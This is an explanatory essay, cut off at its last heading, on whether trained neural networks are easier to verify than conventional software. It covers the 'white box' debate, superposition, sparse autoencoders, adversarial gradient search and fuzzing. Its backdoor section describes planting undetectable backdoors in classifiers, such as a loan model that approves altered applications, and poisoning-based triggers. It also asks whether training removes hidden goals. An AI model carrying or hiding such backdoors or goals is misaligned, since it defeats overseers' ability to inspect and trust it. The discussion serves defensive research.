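# Are trained neural networks easier to verify than conventional software?

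## What is being compared, and the argument from the software record

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from a large set of numbers, which an automatic procedure called training adjusts until the program does well on examples. The behaviour of conventional software comes from source code, which a programmer (or, these days, often an AI system) writes in a language such as C or Python. Large conventional programs contain faults that their makers don't know about, even though the makers can read every line. Some people infer that networks, which have no such lines to read, will be even harder to trust. Others reply that networks give engineers several things that source code does not, so the history of software is too pessimistic a guide to how networks will fare.

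### A set of numbers and a body of code

Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, starts with a network that is about as small as possible, which takes one input x and outputs max(0, 2x + 1). The 2 and the 1 are its weights, also known as parameters, which are set by training and then stay the same for every input. When x = 3, the intermediate value 2x + 1 is 7. When x = −2, it is −3, so the output is 0. This intermediate value is an activation, a number or list of numbers that the network computes on the way to its output and that changes with the input. Useful networks repeat much the same two steps over long lists of numbers and through many layers, first multiplying and adding, then applying a simple nonlinear function.

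The code that carries out these steps is short. Fewer than 100 lines can define a network that learns to recognise objects, as Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out, and after training the same network has millions of weights. Large language models have hundreds of billions. The code is also repetitive. Andrej Karpathy's essay *Software 2.0* sets a typical network beside a production codebase in C++ and finds that each pass through the network costs the same amount of arithmetic, takes the same memory and can hardly fall into an endless loop. (A language model makes one such pass for every fragment of text it produces, so the length of a whole answer still varies.)

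By comparison, version 7.2 of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on phones, servers and much else, has more than 43 million lines, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026). Those lines do very different jobs, from controlling individual devices to scheduling programs, and they change constantly. For version 6.19 alone, Corbet (2026), in *Development statistics for 6.19*, counted 14,344 sets of changes from 2,141 developers, 333 of them newcomers. Large programs have other features that make them hard to verify. They depend on libraries written by outsiders, and they keep state, so what a function does now can depend on what happened an hour ago. They also run many tasks at once on shared memory, so the result can depend on which task gets there first.

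The comparison here concerns only the trained network. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, stress that networks mostly sit inside larger systems, which have specifications of their own. The code around the network in a chatbot or a driving system therefore has all the ordinary problems of software.

It is not obvious which part of a network corresponds to source code. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah compares the weights to a compiled binary (the machine-level file that a computer executes), the network's architecture to the processor, and the activations to the contents of memory. Someone studying a network is then like a reverse engineer who has the binary but no variable names, and who must first work out which stretches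 of memory belong together as one variable. In Karpathy's analogy, the training data and the architecture are the source code, and training is the compiler. The weights are not source code in either analogy, but the two differ on whether a network has readable source at all. In Karpathy's it does, in a sense, though one can read a great many training examples without learning what the finished network will do.

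Neither analogy supplies the record of design intent that engineers get from a well-kept codebase. Design intent is what the makers meant the system and each of its parts to do, and why, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Function names, comments and old messages between developers all record some of it. The makers of a network have intentions for the whole and choose its architecture deliberately, but they have none for individual weights. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, borrows Olah's phrase to describe such systems as "grown more than they are built".

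### Understanding, debugging, testing, proving

People who say that nobody can trust what nobody understands tend to conflate four activities: understanding, debugging, testing and proving. Take a program that computes factorials (the factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 24). Understanding it means knowing how its steps produce the factorial, well enough to say what would happen if someone changed one of them. Debugging it means finding and removing the cause of a wrong answer. Testing it means running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the right ones. Proving it correct means showing that it gives the right result for every input. Alan Turing gave such a proof for a factorial routine in 1949, as Albarghouthi recounts. He proved a small lemma for each instruction, then combined the lemmas to show that the routine always stops and always returns the factorial.

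A tester can check a program without seeing its code, and a programmer can repair one function while understanding only a small fraction of the system. Even complete access does not guarantee understanding. Lillicrap and Kording observe that we have every weight and operation of a trained image classifier and can compute anything we like about it, but still cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog.

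Understanding is the activity where software seems furthest ahead. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that if the Linux kernel reliably does something odd, the people who work on its code can usually explain why, often in minutes. He says that if a language model reliably answers "apple", a satisfying explanation of why it did not answer "banana" might take decades of work. Byrnes wrote this in 2023 as a judgement, without measurements. Even if he is right, his comparison concerns only one of the four activities.

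Testing and proving both require a specification, which is a statement of what a system must and must not do, precise enough to check the system against. Verification means showing, by proof or by evidence of stated strength, that a system meets a specification. Calling a system "verified" therefore makes sense only if we say which specification it meets.

For Turing's routine the specification was complete, because mathematics defines the factorial. Some much larger programs have had comparable treatment, among them seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof. For most of what people want from networks no complete specification exists. Nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat, and Albarghouthi remarks that this is the whole reason for using a network on the task. What people can write down are partial requirements. In the usual form, which Cordeiro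 and colleagues give, a requirement pairs a condition P on the input with a condition Q on the output, and the network f meets it if

for every input x, P(x) implies Q(f(x)).

The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, shows how this works. Its network takes five measurements, such as the distance and angle to another aircraft, and gives a pilot one of five pieces of advice on avoiding a collision. Engineers who had designed the collision-avoidance software wrote nine requirements for the network. One requires that it never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and closing. Verifying this requirement means proving that no such input produces that advice, so a single counterexample is enough to show that the network violates it. A network could satisfy all nine requirements and still give terrible advice in a situation none of them covers. The same is true of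 a C program, so this limit does not by itself favour either side. It affects networks more only because people use them for tasks that are hard to define.

### The argument from the software record

The pessimistic case runs as follows.

1. Software engineers can read all of their source code and can run it again whenever they like, and they have had decades to get good at both.
2. Serious faults survive in their products all the same.
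3. A trained network lacks even the readable source.
4. So anyone who tries to engineer networks without understanding them will fail to make them trustworthy.

A flaw in OpenBSD reported in 2026 supports the second premise. OpenBSD is a free operating system, common in firewalls, whose developers give security very high priority. The project says a team of six to twelve auditors has gone through the critical parts file by file since the summer of 1996, often with several people checking the same code. In 1998 the project added selective acknowledgement (SACK) to its code for TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. SACK lets a receiving computer report exactly which stretches of data have arrived, so that the sender resends only what is missing. The SACK code had a flaw that let a stranger crash any OpenBSD machine that answers over TCP. The flaw remained until early 2026, when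 Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos Preview had found it.

The sending machine keeps a list of "holes", stretches of data that the other side has not yet acknowledged. When a new acknowledgement comes in, the code goes down the list and deletes the holes that the acknowledgement fills. If the acknowledgement reveals a new gap beyond the old ones, the code attaches a new hole to the last entry. The code checked that the end of the acknowledged stretch was plausible but did not check the start, an omission that was normally harmless. It also failed to handle an acknowledgement that both deleted the only hole and called for a new one. In that case there was no last entry left to attach the new hole to, and the kernel would write to an invalid address and crash.

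An attacker could trigger that second case, though it looked impossible because it required a starting number both at or below the start of the hole and above the highest byte acknowledged so far. TCP numbers its bytes with 32-bit integers that wrap round to zero, and OpenBSD compared two of them, a and b, by checking whether a − b was negative as a signed integer. This gives the right order only while the two are within 2³¹ of each other. Because of the missing check, an attacker could send a start about 2³¹ away from the real data. This reversed the results of both comparisons, so the same number met both conditions.

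On 25 March, two weeks before Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, OpenBSD (2026) issued a repair consisting of two small checks. The original programmer's comment on the last hole in the list appears just below one of them: "Last hole is p (and it's not NULL)". The comment preserved the design intent for 27 years, but the belief it recorded was false, and a reader who trusted it would have thought there was nothing to look for.

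One flaw is limited evidence, and this one allowed only a crash, which Plura, in *OpenBSD 7.9*, thinks has probably never happened in practice. The same article repeats the project's claim of only two remotely exploitable holes in a default installation in 30 years, which is a good record. The code was also less closely read than the story suggests, since by OpenBSD's own account the most intense auditing ended in mid-1997, before SACK was added. But the case is not isolated. Carlini and colleagues also describe a flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many video services use. It goes back to code from 2003 and became exploitable after a rewrite in 2010. Triggering it takes a single video frame made of 65,536 separate slices, where real video has a handful, and years of automatic testing with random files had never triggered it. By 2 November Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 suspected vulnerabilities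 to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects. Some of these will not be real, since outside experts had not screened every one, but those experts confirmed 94 percent of the 6,376 candidates they did review.

The second premise therefore holds, at least for programs written in the usual way, but two things complicate using the evidence against networks. First, these faults were easy to recognise once found. A crash is wrong under any specification, whereas a tester of a language model often has no way to settle whether an answer is right, which makes matters worse for networks. Second, about a thousand runs over OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and also turned up several dozen other findings. If such searches become routine, the software record may be better over the next decade than over the last three, and networks will have to be compared with that improved record.

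### The form of the reply

The argument is that software engineers failed even though they had more to work with, so network engineers, who have less, will fail too. This is sound only if network engineers have less in every respect. If they lack readable source but have other resources that software engineers never had, the conclusion may still be true, but it no longer follows, and one has to weigh those resources against the loss. The reply removes a reason for pessimism, but a reason for confidence would require further evidence.

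Much of the case for optimism began as a comparison with brains rather than with software. Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists what makes an artificial network easier to study than a living one: researchers can record every neuron on millions of inputs, read every connection, switch parts off, and share identical copies with colleagues. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, in the essay that Byrnes answers, likewise contrast experiments on an AI, whose memory researchers can reset each time, with those of psychology and social science. Anyone with a copy of the weights has much better access to the system they study than a neuroscientist does, but a programmer with a debugger can already stop a program at any line, inspect its memory and start again. The advantages of neural networks therefore count against the software record only to the extent that they go beyond what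 programmers can already do.

Six candidates are on offer.

- Access. Whoever holds the weights can read and change every number in the network. (Whether this makes it a "white box" is a quarrel about words as much as facts.) It would count in favour if people who looked inside caught faults that outside tests had missed, and against if the numbers told them no more than a debugger tells a programmer.
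- Gradients. A gradient is the rate at which an output changes with each input, activation or weight, and one backward pass through the network yields all of these rates together. The claim gains if searches that follow gradients find failures that equally costly blind searches do not; it suffers if such searches come back empty from networks that later fail.
- Reruns. The same input and settings should give the same result, cheaply and as often as anyone likes. Exact repetition on the machines that serve real users would support this. Results that drift from run to run would tell against it, as would tools that already replay conventional programs just as faithfully.
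- Statistical testing. Engineers can put a network through enormous numbers of cases and estimate how often it fails. What matters is whether rates from before release hold up afterwards, or whether the worst failures are too rare, or too unlike the test cases, to show up in the sample.
- Uniform structure. Since networks consist of the same few operations over and over, a tool for one might serve for the next. Evidence for this would be methods and findings that carry over to new models with little rework, and evidence against it would be investigators who have to start afresh each time.
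- The training record. The data, settings and saved intermediate versions from which a model came could let investigators trace a bad behaviour to its origin. Cases where they did so, and where a change to the data then removed the behaviour, would speak for it. Lost or secret records would speak against it, and so would methods that point to the wrong examples.

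## Full access to the parameters

A person has white-box access to a system if they can read and change everything inside it at any step, and if reading it doesn't alter what the system does. For a neural network, this means access to every weight and every activation, on any input. A company that trains a model has this access, and so does anyone who downloads a model with published weights. A customer who sends questions to a company's servers sees only the answers. Someone can have white-box access without understanding how the system works.

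### From brains to software

Olah's list of advantages over neuroscience, in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, has six entries, and programmers already have a version of most of them.

| Advantage over studying a brain | What programmers have |
|---|---|
| Researchers can record every neuron's response to any number of stimuli, with no noise and no lab work. | A debugger can record any variable, though it slows the program down and can change its timing. |
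| They know the strength of every connection, which a wiring map of a brain would still lack. | They have the source code, often with names and comments. |
| Many neurons share the same weights, which leaves fewer to study: about 1,000 in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, against some 150 million in the first visual area of the human brain. | A function that a program calls from a thousand places needs only one reading. |
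| They can construct an input that excites a chosen neuron strongly, and so see what makes it fire. | Testing tools search for inputs that reach a chosen line, usually without a gradient to follow. |
| They can switch neurons off, force them to a value or edit single weights. | They can change a variable in mid-run or rewrite the line. |
| Everyone can study the same network, so findings accumulate. | Everyone can study the same version of a program. |

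Known connections, reused parts and identical copies therefore don't make networks easier to verify than software. The constructed inputs depend on gradients, which are a separate advantage. Access alone mostly adds a better kind of recording.

Part of the improvement is that copying an activation out of a network doesn't change the calculation. In a program that runs many tasks on shared memory, by contrast, attaching a debugger delays some of them, and a fault that depended on the timing may disappear while the programmer is looking for it (a "heisenbug"). A large web service is even harder to inspect, because it runs on thousands of machines and nobody can stop them all at the same instant to record their state. A network's output also depends on only a few things: the weights, the inference code and its settings, the input, and any random numbers used to pick words.

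The other difference is that a network's activations appear in the same places every time. A researcher can run a million sentences through a model and get a table with a million rows and the same columns in each. A conventional program takes a different path on each input and creates and discards variables as it runs, so a log of a million runs has no such common columns. Common columns let researchers do statistics on a system's internals, and much interpretability research consists of this, but the columns don't come with labels saying what they represent.

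### The quarrel over "white box"

In September 2023, Nora Belrose, an interpretability researcher then at the research group EleutherAI, set out what she called the white box argument in the essay *AI pause will likely backfire*. She argued that parents and teachers can't observe most of what goes on in a child's brain, so they have to rely on examples, rewards and punishments, whereas the makers of a network have "full read-write access" to its internals and can calculate how to change every weight to improve whatever score they choose. Belrose added that people can analyse and manipulate networks, like any computer program, "at essentially no cost". That November, Belrose and Quintin Pope repeated the claim that AIs are white boxes in *AI is easy to control*.

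Byrnes thought the part about cost was plainly wrong. In an exchange with Belrose that autumn, he imagined handing a software engineer a one-terabyte compiled program. The engineer could look at every bit and step through the execution, but Byrnes predicted that they would still call it closer to a black box. Belrose answered that the program is a white box in a minimal sense but is very hard to change into something useful, whereas anyone with a trillion weights can retrain them to do many things. Byrnes replied that being easy to change is different from being a white box, since a black box with plenty of knobs on the outside is also easy to adjust.

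By December, Byrnes wanted everyone to stop using both terms, as he wrote in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. He granted that developers can view all of a language model's weights and activations and run gradient descent on it, which nobody can do even to a mouse. He also cited his contrast between the Linux kernel, which would take minutes to explain, and a language model, which would take decades. In his view, neither fact alone is enough to make anyone optimistic or pessimistic.

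Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, answered the November essay in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023). Soares agreed that having the weights was a reason for hope, but thought the slow pace of interpretability undermined it. He also expected research into how networks work to make them more capable before it made them safe. Pope replied that Soares had missed the point. He said the essay's claim was that optimisation with access to a system's internals controls it better than optimisation without that access, even if the person doing it has no idea how the system works, and that this had almost nothing to do with interpretability.

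Much of this disagreement is about the meaning of "white-box." Software testers call a test "white-box" when they design it from the code, and security researchers call an attack "white-box" when the attacker has the weights. Neither usage implies that anyone understands the code or the weights. Networks are white boxes in this sense, and Byrnes and Soares both concede that the parameters are accessible. Large networks are not white boxes if the term implies that one can see how they work, and Pope doesn't claim in the reply that they are.

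Two factual disagreements remain, over how long it takes to explain what a network does and over whether training removes bad tendencies that nobody has seen. On the second, Belrose argues that gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that improves the score, is almost impossible to trick, because everything the model computes enters into the calculation. A secret plan to commit murder would do nothing for the model's score, and gradient descent tends to find simple solutions, so training would probably remove the plan. Byrnes points out that people can harbour a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it. But he suspects this is because brains adjust desires by a cruder method than gradient descent, so his example counts more against future AI systems built like brains than against today's language models.

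Belrose's argument has a gap even for language models. If a tendency doesn't affect the score on any training example, the gradient doesn't directly push against it, and its survival depends on indirect pressures such as the bias toward simplicity. Belrose asserts that these pressures are strong enough to remove it but offers no measurement.

Pope's version is easier to defend, but it is a claim about changing a system, which is separate from verifying the changed system. A developer who has trained a model not to give a bad answer still has to find out whether it gives that answer on other inputs. Testing may reveal this, and access to the weights adds something only if the developer can learn from them what the tests did not show.

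### Why the numbers do not read like code

A programmer who needs to track whether a message is in French will usually store that fact in its own variable. Some neurons look like such variables. For example, neuron 447 in one layer of InceptionV1, studied by Olah and his colleagues, detects cars. Many other neurons respond to several unrelated things. Networks use distributed representations, in which each feature of the input is spread over many neurons and each neuron helps represent many features.

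One cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by training very small networks to compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. Superposition appeared when the features were sparse, meaning that each was absent from most inputs.

A network with two neurons can hold three features like this. Suppose the features are "French", "computer code" and "recipe", and that each one, when present, adds a fixed pair of numbers to the two activations:

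- French adds (1, 0)
- code adds (−0.5, 0.87)
- recipe adds (−0.5, −0.87)

The three pairs, drawn as arrows, point 120 degrees apart. To measure how strongly a feature is present, the next layer multiplies the activations by that feature's pair, number by number, adds the two products, and replaces any negative result with zero. For a French text, the activations are (1, 0), and the readings are correct, with 1 for French and 0 for the others. For a French recipe, the activations are (0.5, −0.87), and the readings are about 0.5 for both French and recipe, half their true strength, and 0 for the third feature. If all three features are present, the arrows cancel to (0, 0) and every reading is zero. The arrangement saves a neuron and works well as long as the features seldom occur together.

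It also makes the neurons hard to read. When the first neuron is at −0.5, the text might be code or a recipe. No single neuron stands for French, code or recipes, so an investigator who doesn't know the three arrows sees only pairs of numbers. Even an investigator who knows them can't be sure which features are present, because (1, 0) could mean French at strength 1, or French at strength 2 with code and recipe at strength 1 each. The natural guess is the explanation that uses the fewest features.

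### Recovering the features

Sparse autoencoders automate this guess. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the recorded activations of the first. It takes a list of activations a, turns it into a much longer list f in which most entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild a from f:

f = max(0, Wa + b), a′ = Vf + c

Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make the following as small as possible:

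|a − a′|² + λ × (the sum of the entries of f)

The first term penalises bad reconstructions and the second penalises the use of many features at once, with λ setting the balance between them. In the example above, an autoencoder with three entries in f would ideally learn the three arrows as the columns of V. Researchers don't specify the features in advance. They name each one afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it most, and they increasingly use another language model to do the naming.

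Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on a one-layer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They extracted more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Human raters found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues then applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, with up to 34 million features in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers forced it to a high value, the model described itself as the bridge, which is good evidence that the feature affects what the model does.

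The same work showed that many features were missing. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them in their largest autoencoder. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, then ran GPT-4 with the reconstructed activations in place of the real ones. GPT-4 then performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, so what the autoencoder left out evidently mattered a lot to performance.

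The features also depend on how the autoencoder was set up. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on one layer of the open model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point, and found that about 30 percent of the features were shared between autoencoders. This is a problem for anyone hoping to recover something like a program's variables. Two people who decompile the same binary may name the variables differently, but they should agree much more closely on what the variables are.

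The trials most relevant to verification test sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), compared classifiers built on autoencoder features with ordinary ones on 113 datasets, including under conditions chosen to favour the autoencoders, such as scarce or mislabelled data. The features gave no consistent advantage. That year, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' messages and found that a simple classifier trained on the raw activations did better than classifiers trained on autoencoder features. The team then gave the method lower priority.

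Those results count against sparse autoencoders but give some support to the value of access, because the simple classifier, known as a probe, also needs the activations. A probe can detect a signal inside the model that may not show in its answer, and nobody has to understand how the model produces that signal. A programmer can do something similar by adding a check on a variable, but has to know which variable to check, while a probe finds the relevant combination of activations from labelled examples. To provide those examples, somebody has to know in advance what kind of problem to look for.

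None of this meets Byrnes's standard, a satisfying account of why the model gave one answer and not another. Early work came closest to it with a small part of an image classifier. Olah recounts that Cammarata and colleagues (2021) reimplemented a sizeable chunk of the network from scratch and spliced it into the model. Being able to rebuild a part by hand is strong evidence of understanding it. For language models, researchers have since turned to methods such as attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on a single input.

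### Faults that nobody can find in the weights

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, some networks can have faults that even an ingenious investigator with access to every weight could not find.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier is accurate on every test the bank runs, but it contains a backdoor. Anyone with a secret key can get any application approved by altering it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. The question is whether the bank can discover the backdoor by examining the classifier.

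The backdoor is white-box undetectable if no efficient test can tell the tampered classifier from an honest one. More exactly, let D be any test that runs in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the classifier) and answers "tampered" or "clean". D may inspect the architecture, all the weights and the training data. Undetectability requires that

|Pr[D answers "tampered" on a tampered classifier] − Pr[D answers "tampered" on an honest one]|

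be negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the classifier grows. A test that catches tampering would then raise the alarm just as often over honest classifiers.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two kinds of model, random Fourier features and a simple type of network with one hidden layer. Both rely on a layer of randomly chosen features, and neither resembles a modern language model. They also proved a result for any model, but in that case the backdoor is hidden only from an investigator who can only send inputs and see outputs. The first result refutes the claim that access to the parameters always suffices. It doesn't show that access is worthless, and it leaves open how far the problem extends to the networks people actually use.

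The theorem is also about deliberate sabotage, whereas the faults in OpenBSD and FFmpeg were accidents. There is no reason to expect honest training to produce faults that are as hard to find as a cryptographic secret. Conventional programs can be sabotaged in this way too. In 2006 the US standards agency NIST published a random-number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, whose specification included some unexplained constants. A year later Shumow and Ferguson pointed out that whoever had chosen the constants might hold a secret number that would let them predict the output. Reading the public specification could not reveal whether anyone held such a number. Software engineers can guard against this by distrusting constants that nobody can justify, but nearly all the numbers in a trained network are of that kind.

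The proofs depend on problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. The proof for random Fourier features relies on continuous learning with errors, which is roughly the task of telling pure random noise from noise with a faint regular pattern along one secret direction. An efficient solution would also give an efficient quantum algorithm for long-studied problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The proof for the one-hidden-layer network assumes that nobody can efficiently detect a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph.

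Anthropic's AI models found a new quantum attack on lattice problems, which the company published on 30 November 2026. An independent researcher told NPR that the attack was theoretically surprising (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). It is useless in practice because it would require a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that the attack applies to structured lattice problems, including Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. For some choices of parameters, it runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but far faster than exponential.

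The lattice problems behind the 2022 theorem don't have that extra structure. Anthropic reports less long-term confidence in structured lattices and, because of three companion papers, more confidence in unstructured ones, in a statement reprinted in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026). The attack therefore leaves the lattice assumption intact, perhaps with slightly more support than before, and has no bearing on planted cliques. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, one of the four people who proved the theorem, told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to try to break cryptography, because nothing else would make anyone trust it more.

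*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows a limit on a more ordinary kind of backdoor, one that gets into a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the secret trigger condition, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure and recover the condition. If the condition is too hard for the defender to learn, it was also too hard for the model, so the backdoor never worked. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, both the attack and the reconstruction succeeded when the secret condition was easy, and both stayed at chance when it was hard.

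The result doesn't contradict the 2022 theorem, because that theorem's backdoors don't enter through the labels. The central proof also relies less on the weights than one might expect, since the defender never inspects the suspect model and only reruns the training on labelled examples. Kaneko acknowledges that white-box access does not by itself supply a representative set of these examples. In one family of tests, existing methods for searching a model for its triggers produced good enough labels for moderately complex conditions, but the defender needed more examples as the conditions grew more complex.

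Where detection fails, a client can try to make a backdoor harmless without finding it. Training the delivered model a little further does not always remove hidden behaviour, since Goldwasser and colleagues show that some of their backdoors survive gradient descent. Adding random noise to each input can work if the client knows roughly how large the attacker's alterations are. The remaining option is to require the company to prove that it carried out the agreed training procedure honestly, including its random choices. This takes the company considerably more work than training alone. It suits a client who knows exactly what procedure to ask for and is buying only computing power, but a client who is also paying for the company's expertise has no agreed procedure to check against.

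## Using gradients to search for failures

Even if nobody can interpret a network's weights, one can use them to compute how to change an input so that the output gets worse. This calculation relies on differentiability. A function is differentiable at a point if its graph looks more and more like a straight line as one zooms in, so a tiny change in the input produces a proportional change in the output. The ratio of the output change to the input change is the slope, and a gradient is a list of such slopes.

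### One backward pass

The small network max(0, wx + b), with weights w = 2 and b = 1, outputs 7 at x = 3. A small increase in x raises the output by twice the increase, a small increase in w raises it by three times the increase, and a small increase in b raises it by the same amount. The slopes for x, w and b are therefore 2, 3 and 1.

Backpropagation finds all of these slopes together. It works back from the output towards the input, multiplying the slopes of the steps and reusing each intermediate result for everything that feeds into it. Albarghouthi points out that this works because a network's operations form a graph without loops. For a network with a billion weights, the backward pass takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once. Without backpropagation, an engineer would have to nudge each weight separately and run the network a billion times.

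Training uses the slopes for the weights. To search for failures, a tester keeps the weights fixed and uses the slopes for the inputs. (Researchers also use gradients to approximate the effect of replacing an activation and to estimate which training examples influenced an answer.)

Most conventional programs give no such signal. Suppose a cash machine refuses any withdrawal larger than the balance. With £100 in the account, it approves every request up to £100 and refuses every larger one, so the slope is zero on both sides of that threshold and undefined at the threshold itself. Faults are even harder to approach gradually. *NEUZZ* (She, Pei and colleagues, 2018) describes a function that equals 1 when an input triggers a fault and 0 otherwise, which is almost entirely flat, with a few sharp jumps. The OpenBSD flaw was like this, since the kernel either crashed or kept running, with nothing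 in between. There are exceptions, such as physics simulations, which consist mostly of arithmetic and can often be differentiated.

### What the gradient saves

Suppose a classifier computes the score 2a − 3b + c and accepts if the score is above zero. At a = 0.5, b = 0.2 and c = 0.1, the score is 1 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.5, so it accepts. Could changing a, b and c by at most 0.1 each make it reject?

The gradient is (2, −3, 1), so lowering a and c and raising b reduces the score the most. At (0.4, 0.3, 0) the score is −0.1, and the classifier rejects. The other seven ways to move every input by the full 0.1 leave the score at 0.1 or higher, so the classifier still accepts. A tester who picked points at random within the allowed range would find a rejection about once in 288 tries.

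Random search becomes hopeless with a thousand inputs. Suppose each has a coefficient of +1 or −1, the score starts at 50, and each input may again move by up to 0.1. Following the gradient lowers the score by 100, to −50. Moving every input by 0.1 in a random direction typically changes the score by only about 3, because most of the moves cancel out. To reach zero, at least 750 of the thousand moves would have to lower the score. The probability of that is the same as getting at least 750 heads in a thousand coin tosses, which is below one in 10⁵⁴.

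Instead of searching at random, a sensible tester who could see the score would nudge one input at a time and learn the right direction for each after a thousand extra runs. The gradient therefore cuts the number of runs by a factor of roughly the number of inputs. That is a large saving for an image with 150,000 inputs, especially as a real network's slopes change after every step and would have to be measured again. Better search methods can narrow the gap. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko et al., 2020) showed that a well-designed random search could fool ordinary image classifiers using only their scores, often within a few hundred tries.

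A tester also needs to know what counts as a failure. For images, the usual criterion is robustness, meaning that a small change to the input should not change the classifier's output. A tester can check this without defining what a panda looks like, because a classifier that recognises a panda in a photograph should still recognise it after a change too slight for a person to notice.

Gradients make it easy to find inputs that a neural network gets wrong, but a decade of research has not removed these failures. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2018) tested a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes with 95.2 percent accuracy. When a gradient search was allowed to change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, accuracy fell to 3.5 percent. Training on such altered images raised accuracy under attack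 to only 45.8 percent, and accuracy on unaltered images fell to 87.3 percent. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024) reported about 74 percent accuracy under attack.

### How testers search conventional programs

Software testers don't have gradients to follow, so they have developed other ways to search for failures. The most common is fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watches for crashes and hangs. *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller, 2023) describes the coverage-guided version, in which the fuzzer starts from a few sample files and alters them at random. It keeps any altered file that reaches code no earlier file had reached, then alters that file in turn. Reaching new code is a sign of progress long before anything crashes,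 and it guides the search roughly as a gradient does in a network.

Coverage is a rough guide, however, because a test can run a faulty line without triggering the fault. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated tools had run a faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without exposing the fault. Coverage gave the tools no basis for favoring a frame with 60,000 slices over one with six, since both ran the same code.

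Symbolic execution deals with this kind of condition more directly. The tool treats the input as an unknown, collects the conditions along a path through the program, and uses a solver to find an input that meets them all. If a fault occurs only when 3x + 7 = 52, a fuzzer choosing 32-bit numbers at random has about one chance in four billion per try, whereas the solver immediately gives x = 15. The method's weakness is the number of paths, since thirty independent yes-or-no branches produce more than a billion. She et al. add that these tools have difficulty modeling memory and the program's environment, so they don't scale to large programs.

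Other researchers have tried to give programs a gradient. NEUZZ, which She and colleagues built, trains a small neural network to predict which branches of a program an input file will reach. It uses the network's gradient to choose which bytes of the file to change. In their 2018 tests on ten programs, NEUZZ found 31 previously unknown bugs that other fuzzers had missed, and in 24 hours it covered three times as many branches as any of the other fuzzers.

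Nicolae and colleagues could not reproduce this advantage. Over 30 runs on each of 23 programs, AFL, a standard coverage-guided fuzzer, covered more code than NEUZZ on 20 of the programs. They argue that a smooth imitation of a program is always wrong at the jumps, which are the points a tester cares about most. The imitation was also trained only on branches that earlier files had reached, so NEUZZ could not use it to target new ones.

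*When Revisiting is Wrong!* (She, Pei and colleagues, 2024) replied that the second team had run NEUZZ in a slow mode by mistake, introduced a bug that cut its runs short, and left out some of its results. With these errors corrected, NEUZZ beat AFL on all four programs in the new comparison, by 2 to 34 percent. The gain was real but far from threefold, and the reply did not include AFL++, the newer fuzzer that had done best in the 2023 tests. Whoever is right about the size of the gain, NEUZZ gets its gradients from an imitation of the program it tests, whereas a tester working on a neural network can compute them from the network itself.

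### Searching by reading the code

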